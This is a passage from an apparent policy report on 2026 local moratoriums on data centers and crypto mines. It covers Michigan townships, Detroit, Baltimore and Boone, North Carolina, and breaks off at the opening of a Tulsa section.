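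Hayes Township, on Lake Michigan just north of Charlevoix, had first voted for a 180-day moratorium on February 9. Its supervisor, Bill Conklin, knew of no data center proposal and doubted that any commercial or industrial parcel was big enough for one. But residents feared that someone might restart Big Rock Point, a decommissioned nuclear plant in the township, to power a data center. Interlochen Public Radio's *Charlevoix-area township passes data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the draft had two exemptions, one by petition and one for an owner who could show that the moratorium left the property without any viable economic use. Conklin explained that the lawyer had included them to head off claims that the township was taking property without compensation. Residents saw the exemptions as loopholes, and the board removed both during the meeting, giving up some legal protection.

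In March the Hayes board changed the moratorium's term to one year. Conklin's public statements since then have not been neutral. In June he wrote to a resident that the township needed an ordinance or some alternative "to thwart any forward progress of a Data Center", and that every elected official had spoken against data centers on the record. He conceded that an outright ban might not be possible, in which case the township would look for every lawful restriction. Hayes Township (2026) published the exchange. If a developer applies, its lawyers will have written evidence of what the board wanted before its committee, which was still meeting in August, had finished its work.

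Big Rapids Township adopted a one-year moratorium in February. At a special meeting on March 25, its zoning administrator explained that the board had removed data centers from the township's industrial park but still allowed them in industrial districts, and that owners of qualifying land could seek a rezoning. One resident asked whether the township could refuse a data center if nobody had demonstrated a need for it (Big Rapids Township, 2026). The question concerned a clause of the zoning act that lawyers were also debating.

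### How many places paused

By early February, Bridge Michigan had counted at least 19 communities that had adopted or proposed moratoriums. As of February 27, the *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) from WKAR, a Lansing station, listed 25 moratoriums that its reporters had confirmed, with the date and usually the length of each. They ranged from a 90-day pause in Dundee Township, since extended, to a two-year pause in Manchester Township. WKAR separately listed places where it could not confirm a vote, such as Saugatuck Township.

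By late April, the news organization MLive had counted 51 cities and townships with moratoriums. Together they cover nearly 1,500 square miles, about the size of Rhode Island and under 3% of Michigan's land. Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026) called the total "almost surely an undercount". The count doubled in two months partly because more boards voted in March and April, and partly because MLive's search widened to include Saugatuck Township. The count also excludes tribal governments such as the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, which in April prohibited AI data centers on its lands until its board decides otherwise.

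The University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) asked local governments directly in its spring 2026 survey. In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, 39% reported a moratorium on large-scale data centers, 33% were considering one and 24% were not. The results differed widely by region:

| Region | Have a moratorium | Considering one |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Lower Peninsula | 64% | 17% |
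| Southwest Lower Peninsula | 42% | 35% |
| East Central Lower Peninsula | 34% | 47% |
| West Central Lower Peninsula | 25% | 29% |
| Upper Peninsula | 17% | 59% |
| Northern Lower Peninsula | 11% | 41% |

Michigan has about 1,850 counties, townships, cities and villages. If 39% of them had a moratorium, the total would be around 700, more than ten times MLive's count. Reporters certainly miss votes in tiny townships, but those cannot account for most of the difference, because the survey's rate was lowest, at 19%, in places with fewer than 1,500 people. Officials who had dealt with the issue may have been more likely to answer the survey, and some may have counted informal pauses as moratoriums. The survey probably shows where moratoriums were common more reliably than it shows how many there were.

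Moratoriums were most common in jurisdictions that described themselves as urban, at 74%, compared with 32% of rural ones. The rate was 59% among places with more than 30,000 people. The southeast had the highest rate of any region. It includes Saline, Lyon and Gibraltar, so officials there had seen projects go badly for their neighbors.

### Officials who declined to pause

Microsoft was considering a $1 billion hyperscale campus in a business park in Lowell Township, outside Grand Rapids. In May the township board rejected a six-month moratorium by five votes to two, although many residents had spoken in favor of it. Some of the audience booed and called for the recall of the members who had voted no. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* quotes one of those members, Andy Vander Ziel, who said he was not an expert and wanted to bring some in before deciding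 on anything, including a moratorium.

The board later set up a committee to draft an ordinance but did not adopt the moratorium the lawyers had also advised, so Microsoft could proceed in the meantime. Dorr Township, also near Grand Rapids, did adopt a 12-month moratorium, which put another Microsoft project on hold, the student newspaper Lanthorn reported.

Other officials saw data centers as an opportunity. Russell Whipple, the mayor of Mason, a small city south of Lansing, said he did not "see them as the boogeyman" and hoped they would transform the city's revenue. Governor Gretchen Whitmer and the Republican House speaker, Matt Hall, both opposed a statewide pause. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, stressed the tax revenue that host communities receive.

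Joe McManus, the supervisor of Garfield Township near Traverse City, objected only to hasty moratoriums. His board first adopted a formal procedure for imposing one and then, on August 25, voted unanimously to halt data centers and cryptocurrency mines for a year. McManus said municipalities with "knee-jerk moratoriums" were "losing in court", as Milligan reported in *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). He may have overstated this, since the suits against Gibraltar and nearby Wixom were only weeks old at most, and Brian Connolly, a real estate researcher at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that moratoriums on a new land use usually hold up unless a municipality keeps extending them.

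### New rules, a repeal and extensions

Mason finished its data center rules before most townships began theirs. It adopted a moratorium in January 2026 and lifted it on February 3, after the council passed Ordinance 266, which created a district for data centers and set standards for them. Lawyers recommended this approach, and Mason completed it in a month. Residents thought the standards were too weak and used a citizen petition to suspend the ordinance. The council repealed it 4–2 on March 17 so that it could write stricter standards, according to Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*.

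Local voters may reject rules that a board writes quickly to protect itself from a developer. At the end of April, Mason had neither a data center ordinance nor a moratorium, and hyperscale developers were reportedly interested in the area. This put the city back in the position Saline Township had been in.

Other places moved more slowly. Henrietta Township, in Jackson County, approved an ordinance in February. Springfield Township discussed a framework that would allow small data centers by right in some districts and hyperscale ones only as a special land use in one industrial district. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, had paused in June 2025 after a noise dispute over a bitcoin mine in a neighboring township. Its draft ordinance would reportedly prohibit commercial data centers and allow only small ones attached to another use. That would satisfy residents who want a ban, but Anema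 warns that such rules are generally unlawful in Michigan. Wixom, under pressure from its lawsuit, considered finishing its rules and ending its moratorium early.

Many boards needed more time. Howell Township extended its original six-month moratorium, and neighboring Genoa Township approved a single six-month extension in August. East Lansing also extended its moratorium that month while it prepared zoning changes. Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would propose strict requirements from the start to avoid the backlash that some of its neighbors had faced (Roth, *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*, 2026). Mason, also in the Lansing region, had just been through such a backlash.

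Oshtemo Township, near Kalamazoo, is going further. On December 3 its planning commission recommended an extension through December 31, 2027, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Planning Commission Recommends Extending Energy and Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The board has scheduled its final vote for December 8. An extra year would bring the township closer to the open-ended delay that Connolly and others regard as the main legal danger.

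Townships were still adopting new moratoriums in November, more than a year after the first pauses. Richland Township, in the same county as Oshtemo, adopted one that also covers battery storage. In Alpena Township, on Lake Huron, every board member present voted for a one-year moratorium on November 23, as reported in The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

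### Ypsilanti Township and the university

The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. The township opposed the project, but public universities in Michigan are exempt from local zoning, so an ordinary moratorium would not bind the university.

The township looked for other things that a data center needs, starting with water. At the request of the city and the township, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority voted on April 22 to withhold water and sewer service from new data centers for a year, pending studies of its capacity, as Oladimeji reported in *A Utility in Ypsilanti has Placed a One-year Freeze* (2026). The university called the measure "discriminatory" and threatened legal action.

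In August the university chose a 144-acre site on Textile Road. It said the center would not make weapons or store hazardous nuclear material, though Los Alamos had confirmed that the center would serve nuclear weapons research. On August 18 the township board unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, aimed at the substations and other equipment that large computing sites need. The board asked for studies of noise and effects on existing electricity customers. 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* describes the vote as a delaying tactic.

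The tactic is inventive but probably harder to defend than a zoning moratorium, because the township can't set zoning rules for the university and a state commission regulates the electric utility. The resolution does address a local effect, since the substations would stand in the township regardless of who the customer was. Supervisor Brenda Stumbo has promised to fight the project "to our very last breath". The halt on electrical infrastructure ends in mid-February 2027 and the one on water in April, unless the boards extend them.

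## Detroit and Baltimore: the debate in two large cities

The Detroit and Baltimore city councils both took up data center moratoriums in March 2026, but only Baltimore's passed a binding one. Detroit's council asked the mayor for a halt, and by August city officials had paused most permits, though the mayor had never formally agreed. Neither city had a pending project on the scale of those in Urbana or Saline Township. Much of the debate was about what kind of data center a built-up city could attract and what burden it would place on residents who already lived with heavy industry and high utility bills.

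### Detroit's request to the mayor

The idea of a moratorium in Detroit came partly from the city's own staff. A February meeting between the building department and several other departments led to a recommendation to seek a halt while the city did research and changed its zoning code. Marcell Todd, the director of the City Planning Commission, described the meeting to the council, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The commission discussed the subject on March 5. Its slides for that meeting, *Data Center Regulation* (2026), note that the zoning code did not specifically address data centers. They also raise a concern about officials elsewhere in Michigan signing non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from revealing a developer's identity or plans.

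Council member Scott Benson then asked the council's policy staff to draft a resolution. The text that Whitaker submitted "urges" Mayor Mary Sheffield to enact a two-year moratorium on "any Data Centers" in the city, and asks the mayor's office and the relevant departments not to issue permits during that time. The city would use the two years to study the grid, water use, noise, and the economic value of data centers compared with other uses of the land. The resolution sets no minimum size. It uses a technology vendor's definition of a data center as a facility that "houses computing infrastructure". That definition is broad enough to cover a hospital's server room.

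The council approved the resolution 6–2 on March 17, with one member absent. Benson said he was "neither pro nor con" on data centers but wanted rules in place before the city had to decide on one. Council member Denzel McCampbell supported the full two years and did not want to add to residents' utility costs. Latisha Johnson had a more immediate reason, because a developer had already pitched a data center for a city-owned site on Shoemaker Street, on the east side.

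Both members who voted no, Council President James Tate and President Pro Tem Coleman Young II, objected to the moratorium's length. Tate thought six months to a year would be enough for the research, and wanted the council to discuss data centers in public before it voted. Later events support his estimate. Benson soon set a deadline of December 31, 2026, about nine months after the vote, for new zoning rules, and Todd expected that to be ample time. The commission's slides describe moratoriums as pauses of two to six months.

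### A pause without an ordinance

Sheffield's signature would not have made the resolution binding, although Planet Detroit wrote that Sheffield would decide whether to "sign" the moratorium. To order a halt through the zoning code, the council would have needed to pass an ordinance after a hearing and a recommendation from the Detroit City Planning Commission.

Sheffield's spokesman, John Roach, promised in March that the mayor would "fully vet the request". On July 1, Roach said Sheffield had still not decided. In a report dated August 5 and cited by Planet Detroit, city planner Eric Fazzini wrote that the administration "has effectively paused the permitting of new principal use data centers" while the commission and the council considered the issue. A principal use is the main use of a site, so the pause would not stop a company from adding servers to its own offices.

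The council therefore got most of what it had asked for, but in a weaker form, because the administration could end the pause at any time without a public vote. A developer who was turned away could also argue that no law allowed the city to refuse. On July 15, before Fazzini's report, nine environmental and community groups had asked Sheffield in a letter for a formal moratorium. Three elected officials also signed the letter, including US Representative Rashida Tlaib and council member Gabriela Santiago-Romero.

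### Writing the rules

Benson set up a working group to advise on the new zoning rules, and it first met on April 10. Julie Jozwiak, representing the electric utility DTE Energy, told the group that "timing is critical" and that cities like Southfield, a Detroit suburb, would "gladly take the business", according to BridgeDetroit. Representatives of development interests agreed. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition similarly argued in the Macomb Daily article that month that a moratorium signals to the industry that a place may not be the best for a large investment.

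According to the same article, DTE's chief executive said in February that local moratoriums had "no impact" on the projects the utility might serve. Both claims can be true, because if a developer leaves Detroit for another city that DTE serves, DTE keeps the customer even though Detroit loses the tax revenue.

Erma Leaphart, an organizer with the environmental group Sierra Club, told the meeting that Detroit needed development but should take its time. Leaphart said Detroit was the largest city in the state and did not need to compare itself with its neighbors. Todd pointed out that the city had also taken care over its rules for casinos and marijuana businesses.

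Critics objected to the makeup of the main working group. Its 33 invitees included six people from DTE, two from the city's economic development agency, two from unions that help build data centers, and one environmental advocate. Press accounts of the meetings don't record what the unions argued. The Detroit People's Platform, a social justice organization, withdrew from the subcommittee on health and the environment, saying that it had too little time and that members could hardly reach a consensus. Michelle Martinez, a University of Michigan environmental researcher on the same subcommittee, said it felt like joining "after the ink had dried". The subcommittee had begun work only in June, and the planning commission started drafting after the working group's meeting on June 12.

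BridgeDetroit (2026) reported in July that Benson called the process "transparent and welcoming" and told residents to take their views to the planning commission, because it was writing the policy. Benson also said the lack of a moratorium was a reason to work quickly. A moratorium might therefore have given the critics more of the time they wanted.

The commission had hoped to have draft language by the end of July. *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance* (Allnutt, 2026) reported that the draft was still weeks away on September 1. Benson's deadline of December 31 left at most four months for the draft, a commission hearing, and a council hearing and vote. A recent Detroit zoning change on the reuse of old public buildings took nearly five months from the commission's hearing to final approval. Another zoning change waited a year between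 the commission's recommendation and the council's hearing. The deadline was therefore ambitious, and there is no public record so far of the council adopting the new rules.

### What would fit in Detroit

Members of the working group agreed early on that hyperscale data centers did not belong in Detroit. Benson called this "a big sigh of relief", because these projects worried people most. The city has plenty of vacant industrial land, but most parcels are too small for a hyperscale campus. The developer of a 1-gigawatt data center planned for Google in Van Buren Township first considered Detroit's former Packard car plant, but found its 38 acres too small. Todd puts the minimum for a hyperscale facility at 250 acres. DTE also told the city that Detroit lacks the 345-kilovolt transmission lines such a site would need.

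But this depends on what counts as hyperscale. By Bommarito's definition, a single building of 250,000 square feet qualifies. A one-story building that size would cover less than six acres, so it would fit on the 14.4-acre Shoemaker site. It would draw at least 50 MW. Raeden's proposed 100 MW data center in Gibraltar would go into an existing building. Detroit may therefore avoid a gigawatt campus but still attract a data center that uses as much power as tens of thousands of homes, if DTE can supply it.

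The Shoemaker proposal shows that developers were interested in smaller sites. The city had invited proposals for the land and listed technology and artificial intelligence among the possible uses. *Council Votes to Slow Down Consideration of Data Centers in Detroit*, by the neighborhood group Morningside Detroit, reports that an unnamed developer responded in late 2025. An aide to Johnson said the proposal was no longer active by July 2026.

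The planned ordinance is supposed to define data centers and sort them into tiers. The commission needs to know which data centers already exist before it can set the thresholds, but in early July officials still had no reliable list of those operating in Detroit. Older telephone and utility buildings that now house servers may appear in city records under other uses. Todd noted that the city also needs a definition before it can decide what to count.

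Water is less of a constraint in Detroit than in many small towns. Gary Brown, director of the water department, told the working group that "capacity isn't an issue", because the system can serve 2 million people. In July, BridgeDetroit (2026) cited estimates that a medium-sized data center can use as much water as about 1,000 households and a large one up to 5 million gallons a day. The larger figure is about what 17,000 households use, and Detroit's system could probably supply it.

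The council still passed a water resolution on July 21, at the request of council member Mary Waters. The draft, which Whitaker (2026) submitted as *Resolution Opposing the Usage of Water Resources for Data Centers*, objects only to "unmitigated" use, meaning use without monitoring or reasonable efforts to save water, though its title sounds like opposition to any use. Like the March resolution, this one isn't binding.

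### The argument over tax revenue

On July 22 the council's policy staff published a report estimating that a 1-gigawatt data center could bring Detroit $107 million in property tax over 20 years, or about $5.4 million a year. Thor promised Urbana less, about $3 million a year, but that would have equaled a third of the small city's budget. The larger sum would matter much less in Detroit. The estimate is also for a project that DTE and the planning commission say the city can't power and has no room for.

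The Great Lakes Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that had signed the July letter to Sheffield, accused the policy staff of plagiarism and relying on industry-friendly sources. The first three paragraphs of the report's conclusion are identical to text by the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a policy research group. The report credits the group in a footnote but doesn't use quotation marks. It also cites the "AI internet" three times, with a warning that it may contain errors. Another source was a study that the Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group, helped commission. The chamber belongs to a coalition that promotes data centers.

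David Whitaker, who heads the policy staff, replied that his office had credited its sources and lacked the expertise to do its own detailed analysis. Eric Lupher, the research council's president, was fairly relaxed about the copying but agreed with the more serious criticism that the report had kept the council's favorable findings on construction jobs and left out its caveats. The Detroit report is therefore weak evidence for the benefits of a data center.

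Another estimate is for a project closer in size to what Detroit could host. According to Michigan Chronicle's *Will Data Centers Revive Michigan Cities or Exploit Them?*, Tyler Marie Theile of the consultancy Anderson Economic Group said a small data center with about 25 full-time workers can generate more than $1.1 million a year in local tax revenue. Only half of those jobs would be new to the community.

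### Baltimore's binding moratorium

Zeke Cohen, the president of Baltimore's city council, presented the moratorium mainly as a response to the cost of living. Pryce's *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills* quotes him as saying the city was "in the midst of an affordability crisis". A moratorium in Baltimore alone can do only a little about bills from BGE (Baltimore Gas and Electric, the local utility), because the city shares a regional grid with data centers far outside its limits. But it can keep new large users off the city's own network while officials decide who should pay for upgrades. The sponsors timed the moratorium to coincide with a state study of data centers. It would also give Maryland's Public Service Commission time to set up a registration process for very large electricity users, as WCBM reported.

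The bill went to a committee hearing on May 7. Much of the discussion concerned which buildings it would cover. WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium* reports that some officials feared it would apply to unrelated projects. A construction project on Johns Hopkins University's main campus may have been one example. The university said the project was not a data center, according to Particle.news' *Baltimore Council Panel Advances One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers*, an automated news digest.

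The bill's definition covers facilities for remote data storage, processing and distribution that are "capable of" using 10 MW or more. A site with a 12 MW connection that normally uses 6 MW would therefore still fall under the moratorium.

The Baltimore City Council passed the bill on May 11. Supporters rallied outside before the vote, and Brittany Baker of the CCAN Action Fund, a climate group, called data centers a threat to climate goals, ratepayers, water and public health. The measure, Council Bill 26-0158, then went to Mayor Brandon Scott, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*.

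Scott appears to have signed the bill within days. The NAACP (2026) said in a May 13 statement that Scott had cited its research as guiding his decision to "sign off". It also said that the council passed the bill that day, but the vote was two days earlier, so May 13 may be the date Scott signed. If so, the moratorium runs until about May 2027. The nine-month study would end around February if it began promptly, leaving the council about three months to turn the findings into rules. Detroit's recent zoning changes suggest that three months is a short time for this, and Baltimore may need an extension.

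Baltimore's moratorium is more secure than Detroit's pause but narrower in one respect, because it would allow a 9 MW data center. Detroit's pause has no size threshold for sites whose main use is a data center. Other large cities also chose binding measures. In July, Cleveland's council paused new standalone data centers for three months (City of Cleveland, *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers*, 2026), and Milwaukee's council passed a moratorium in October (Jannene, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

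### Neighborhoods with factories already

Opponents in Urbana and Saline Township wanted to protect farmland and groundwater, while residents of Detroit's east side argued that their neighborhoods already had too much industry. The Shoemaker site is just north of a Stellantis car factory. "Too often, things are imposed on our communities," said Ricky Ackerman of the nonprofit Eastside Community Network, referring to the factory, at a town hall meeting covered by BridgeDetroit. The network set up a study group so that residents could write their own recommendations. David Bell, director of the city's building department, also acknowledged that industry had harmed Detroit residents over the years.

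Leaphart suggested that the city limit data centers according to how many already operate there, instead of judging each proposal on its own. This would address the residents' complaint more directly than noise limits or setbacks, because several projects could each meet the code and together still place a heavy burden on one neighborhood. In Baltimore too, the committee discussed whether data centers would hurt low-income and minority communities most, according to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), a summary of the May 7 hearing.

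Detroit has the kind of vacant industrial land that Homier and others recommended for data centers. Some of the Packard parcels failed to sell at auction after a tax foreclosure in 2022. In February 2026 Sheffield's administration ended a plan to build housing, a skate park and an industrial building on part of the site. But people often live next to old industrial land. Damian Carlisle, a Detroiter, told WXYZ (2026) that he wanted to see apartments on the Shoemaker site.

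The shortage of transmission lines may not protect these neighborhoods either. Fazzini's report says that a hyperscale data center might be possible in Detroit if it had its own power source, such as a new natural gas plant. Eden Bloom of the Detroit People's Platform warned that on-site power generation could bring more pollution to the city.

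## Boone, North Carolina: a ban before any developer applied

Boone is a college town in the mountains of northwestern North Carolina. When its council approved a moratorium on data centers on March 23, 2026, no developer had applied to build one there, so unlike Urbana and Gibraltar, the town had no site plan to deal with. Mayor Dalton George, who proposed the moratorium, described it as "trying to get ahead of it" in WFAE's *Boone approves data center development moratorium*. George also wanted lasting prohibitions, but the town attorney had told the council that state law was an obstacle.

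### From public comment to a vote

The council adopted a moratorium 26 days after first discussing one on February 25. Town of Boone's *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026), the agenda packet for the final vote, contains the staff report, the draft ordinance and minutes of the first discussion.

During public comment at that meeting, Hannah Woodburn of MountainTrue, a regional environmental group, and Alex Edgerton, a resident, supported a moratorium. George then raised the subject with the council and pointed to Canton, another mountain town, which had adopted a moratorium two weeks earlier. Jane Shook, the planning director, explained that Boone's development code did not define data centers and that a pause would give staff time to study them and draft rules. Council member Eric Plaag moved that staff prepare a one-year moratorium, and the council agreed unanimously.

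Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, the notice a town must give depends on the moratorium's length. A moratorium of 60 days or less requires only one newspaper notice, at least seven days before a hearing. A longer one requires the same notice and hearing as an ordinary zoning change. The town must publish a notice in two successive weeks, the first between 10 and 25 days before the hearing. Boone published its notices in the Watauga Democrat on March 11 and March 18, and met the deadline because the first ran 12 days before the hearing.

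Nearly 100 residents came to the hearing on March 23. The council voted 5–0 that evening, and the moratorium took effect the same day.

### The four required statements

State law requires every moratorium to include four statements at the time of adoption. Boone's draft ordinance handles them as follows:

1. **The problem, and why the alternatives are inadequate.** The town listed power demand, noise, water use, hazardous materials, electronic waste, liquid coolants and a poor fit with Boone's terrain. The only alternative it described was to rely on its existing rules, which it said did not adequately address these effects.
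2. **The approvals on hold, and how the halt will help.** The town will not accept or approve applications for a cryptocurrency mine, data processing facility, data center or "similar use". The halt gives staff and the planning commission time to write standards.
3. **An end date, and why the halt must last that long.** The moratorium ends on March 22, 2027, or when the council adopts new rules, if that is sooner. The draft asserts that this length is "reasonably necessary" without arguing the point.
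4. **The planned work, with a schedule.** Staff study the effects in the first three months and draft a code amendment by month six. Public workshops follow in months six to ten, and a hearing and final vote in the last two months.

The schedule is the strongest part of the draft. It also supplies the argument missing from the third statement, because the planned work fills the whole year. The second statement is weaker because the draft neither defines a data center nor sets a minimum size, so, like Detroit's resolution, it could cover an ordinary server room. The town's industrial rules already address noise, dust, odors and electrical disturbance, although staff wrote that those rules were meant for factories.

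These details would matter in a lawsuit, because the local government has to prove that it followed the required procedure. Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. In Boone, no application was on hold, so nobody had an obvious reason to sue.

### Why the moratorium covers cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners run computers around the clock to process transactions in a digital currency and earn new coins in return. A large mine is in effect a single-purpose data center, and neighbors make the same complaints about its noise and power use.

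Boone probably included mining because of the region's recent history, though the staff report does not give a reason. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), another state page of Bommarito's inventory, shows that the western North Carolina counties of Buncombe, Cherokee, Henderson and Madison adopted moratoriums covering crypto mines in 2023. McDowell County banned new mines in January 2024. The town of Waynesville also banned mining and confined traditional data centers to certain industrial districts, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*.

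There was also a practical reason to treat data centers and crypto mines together. A crypto mine in Marble, in Cherokee County, has since switched to AI work. If Boone had halted only data centers, a company could have opened a crypto mine and converted it later.

Boone's staff may have borrowed the idea and some of the wording from Gates County, in the northeast of the state. One clause of Boone's draft, on the time needed to study the issues and amend the code, is nearly identical to a clause in the county's *Data Center Moratorium*, an ordinance that a local radio station reported on in December 2025.

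### Power, water and mountain land

George's main practical objection was about electricity. He told The Appalachian, the student newspaper at Appalachian State University, that Boone's utility was small and that the strain of a data center "cannot be overstated". Staff in Watauga County, which surrounds Boone, put a small data center at 1 to 10 MW and a mid-size one at 10 to 100 MW, which can rival the demand of a rural electric cooperative's whole service area, according to WataugaOnline's *Watauga County Commissioners Meet Tuesday* (2026). Jason Walker, the county's planning director, said the county lacked the capacity for such a load. Developers would therefore need new grid connections before they could open a large data center.

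Edgerton feared that a data center would strain limited water supplies and displace residents while the area was still recovering from Hurricane Helene, which struck in September 2024. Andy Hill, also of MountainTrue, said data centers could discharge superheated water and harm aquatic life, fishing, tourism and the local brewing industry.

Plaag said that some data centers use coolants instead of water, and asked what happens to the coolants at the end of their life. Hill replied that operators often mix these chemicals with water and that they can pollute groundwater. Some of these objections apply to different designs, since closed-loop cooling reduces water use but leaves a liquid to dispose of. The minutes give no figures for either risk, so both remained open questions for the study that Boone promised for the first three months.

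WUNC's *Boone to weigh temporary ban on data centers* (2026) reported that the town also questioned in its planning documents how a large facility would fit Boone's topography. Steep land makes a big, flat building more disruptive but also leaves fewer places to put one. County staff still warned that Watauga's cool climate, available land and fiber-optic lines made it more attractive to developers than many rural mountain counties realize.

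Staff also cited town plans that commit Boone to becoming climate-neutral. Energy use in homes and commercial buildings accounts for 38% of the community's greenhouse gas emissions, and a data center running on electricity from fossil fuels would add to those emissions.

Supporters of data centers in the area pointed to jobs and economic growth. George answered that "the economic benefit of data centers is overstated", but the coverage includes no estimate from either side. Hill told the council that Boone already had a diverse economy and should protect the natural resources it depended on, an argument that was harder to make in Canton.

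### Canton and Watauga County

Canton lost more than 1,000 jobs when its paper mill closed. Out-of-town companies then asked about using the site for data centers. On February 11, the town's Board of Aldermen unanimously adopted a 12-month moratorium. At least 100 people came to the hearing, and dozens had to listen from outside in the cold, according to Public Radio East's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026).

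Anthony Rickman, a former mill worker, said the town needed a business that would create jobs. Others worried that a data center's small permanent staff would not replace the jobs Canton had lost. Tabbitha Ross, a farmer, recalled that the mill's water use had sometimes interrupted the town's supply, and asked how a data center would have enough. Mayor Zeb Smathers said that "post-mill Canton only gets a few chances" to get its future right. Unlike Boone, which was acting on a general concern, Canton had a specific site to protect for a better use.

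Boone's moratorium also does not cover land just beyond the town limits. The town once had zoning power over a surrounding belt, but the state legislature abolished that power and the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the law, Wood reported in *Commissioners Unanimously Approve HILU Recommendations Before Moratorium Expires*. A developer turned away by Boone could therefore look for a site just outside town, under county rules.

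Watauga County regulates disruptive industries through its High Impact Land Use Ordinance, which did not define or regulate data centers. On the night of Boone's vote, the county commissioners unanimously scheduled an April 21 hearing on a county moratorium, which Walker had proposed should last one year. The commissioners could also send the matter to their planning board or hold work sessions first. Bommarito's inventory still listed the county's moratorium as pending on April 30, and there is no public record of a final vote.

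The state university is another gap in the ban. Joyce, Lovelady and Morris (2026) explain in *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* that since October 2025, projects managed or authorized by the University of North Carolina system have been exempt from local development rules in four counties, including Watauga. Appalachian State, which is part of that system, has announced no data center, but if it planned one, Boone would be in much the same position as Ypsilanti Township.

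### The limit on down-zoning

George said after the vote that the council would keep pursuing both regulations and prohibitions. But in February the town attorney, Allison Meade, had told the council that data centers already counted as a permitted manufacturing use in the M-1 district. Staff could not propose removing them because that would be illegal down-zoning, though the town could add standards.

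Down-zoning means changing the zoning rules so that owners can do less with their land. North Carolina councils could do this on their own initiative until December 2024, when a Hurricane Helene relief bill with a section on zoning became law. The legislature overrode the governor's November veto on December 11, according to North Carolina General Assembly's *S382* (2024). In Axios' *Helene relief bill also targets the power of cities in North Carolina* (2024), Scott Mooneyham of the state's League of Municipalities said local governments had too little time to respond to the zoning section. The law makes a permanent ban difficult in Boone, where Edgerton had cited the hurricane as a reason to keep data centers out.

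As Joyce and colleagues explain, a local government now needs the written consent of every affected owner for a zoning change that does any of the following:

- lowers the density of development allowed on the land
- reduces the number of permitted uses
- creates a nonconformity outside residential districts, meaning that an existing lot, building or use no longer meets the code

Banning data centers in the M-1 district would reduce its permitted uses. Noise limits or coolant disposal rules look safer, as Meade advised. But the Carolina Journal opinion article *NC's down-zoning ban* warns that even new setbacks could count as down-zoning if they reduce how much an owner can build.

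Acting early does help with nonconformities. *Twilight Zone?* (2026), a law review article, gives the example of a district that already has data centers, where the government cannot bar new ones and exempt the old without the owners' consent. Jackson County planning director Michael Poston gave this problem as a reason to pause before a data center arrives (Perri, 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*). If Boone's M-1 district contains no data center, new standards cannot make one nonconforming.

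Boone might have an argument for going further. The law protects uses "specified in a zoning ordinance", and Boone's code never mentions data centers. Staff wrote that the category Boone would apply to them, "Manufacturing, Other", was created for making and packaging goods. The town could therefore claim that data centers were never a permitted use. Meade did not take that view. Joyce and colleagues list newly created land uses among the questions the law leaves open.

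In January 2026, Clay County, also in the mountains, adopted a standalone ordinance that prohibits commercial data centers, including those with a peak demand of 2 MW or more. The down-zoning limit covers only amendments to zoning regulations and maps, so it may not apply to such an ordinance unless a court decides that the ordinance is in effect zoning. Watauga County could try something similar through its High Impact Land Use Ordinance.

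A mistake is now riskier for a town because the state budget act of July 2026 gives challengers three years instead of one to contest the text of a zoning rule, and lets trade associations sue on behalf of their members. If a court finds the town liable, it must order the town to pay the challenger's legal fees, according to the law firm Poyner Spruill. Landowners can also demand a binding written answer on how the code applies to a given set of facts. An owner in Boone's M-1 district could use this to ask whether a data center is allowed there, and Meade's advice suggests the answer would be yes.

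Legislators introduced several bills in 2025 to undo the down-zoning limit, but only the town of Mills River won an exemption, for its new development code. The limit was still in force in September 2026, when Forsyth County staff told commissioners that it restricted their options too (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*).

### Is one year the legal maximum?

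Council member Virginia Roseman asked in February whether Boone could adopt a longer moratorium than Canton's. According to the minutes, George replied that he would support one year. In Clyde, a town near Canton, an attorney named Lay said in April that case law and legislative guidance limit moratoriums to about a year.

The statute contains no such number. It requires a "reasonable" duration, no longer than the government needs to resolve the problem. Surry County adopted a two-year moratorium in July (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*), and Cary approved an 18-month one in August (ABC11, 2026, *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development*). These votes do not prove that a court would accept either length, but one year is a cautious choice rather than a fixed limit.

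Extending the moratorium would be harder than adopting it. Boone would have to take all the reasonable steps in its own schedule and show that new facts, not just slow drafting, justified more time.

The town also has a strong reason to adopt its standards before the moratorium expires. Under North Carolina's "permit choice" rule, a developer can choose the old version of any rules that change after they apply. If Boone missed the deadline, a developer could apply the next day and keep the existing manufacturing rules.

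Boone has no draft standards on public record so far. Under the town's schedule, staff should have finished a draft in late September 2026, and public workshops should run until about January 22, 2027. That would leave the council two months to hold a hearing and vote before the moratorium ends.

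## Tulsa, Oklahoma: a pause that exempted Project Anthem

On March 25, 2026, Tulsa's council voted for a moratorium on data centers but let construction continue on Project Anthem, a $1 billion hyperscale campus in east Tulsa. It also exempted the project's second phase, planned for land that the city had intended for houses. The moratorium applied to later proposals and gave the planning office nine months to reconsider a 2024 rule that treated data centers as unlikely to disturb their neighbors.

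### Data centers as light industry

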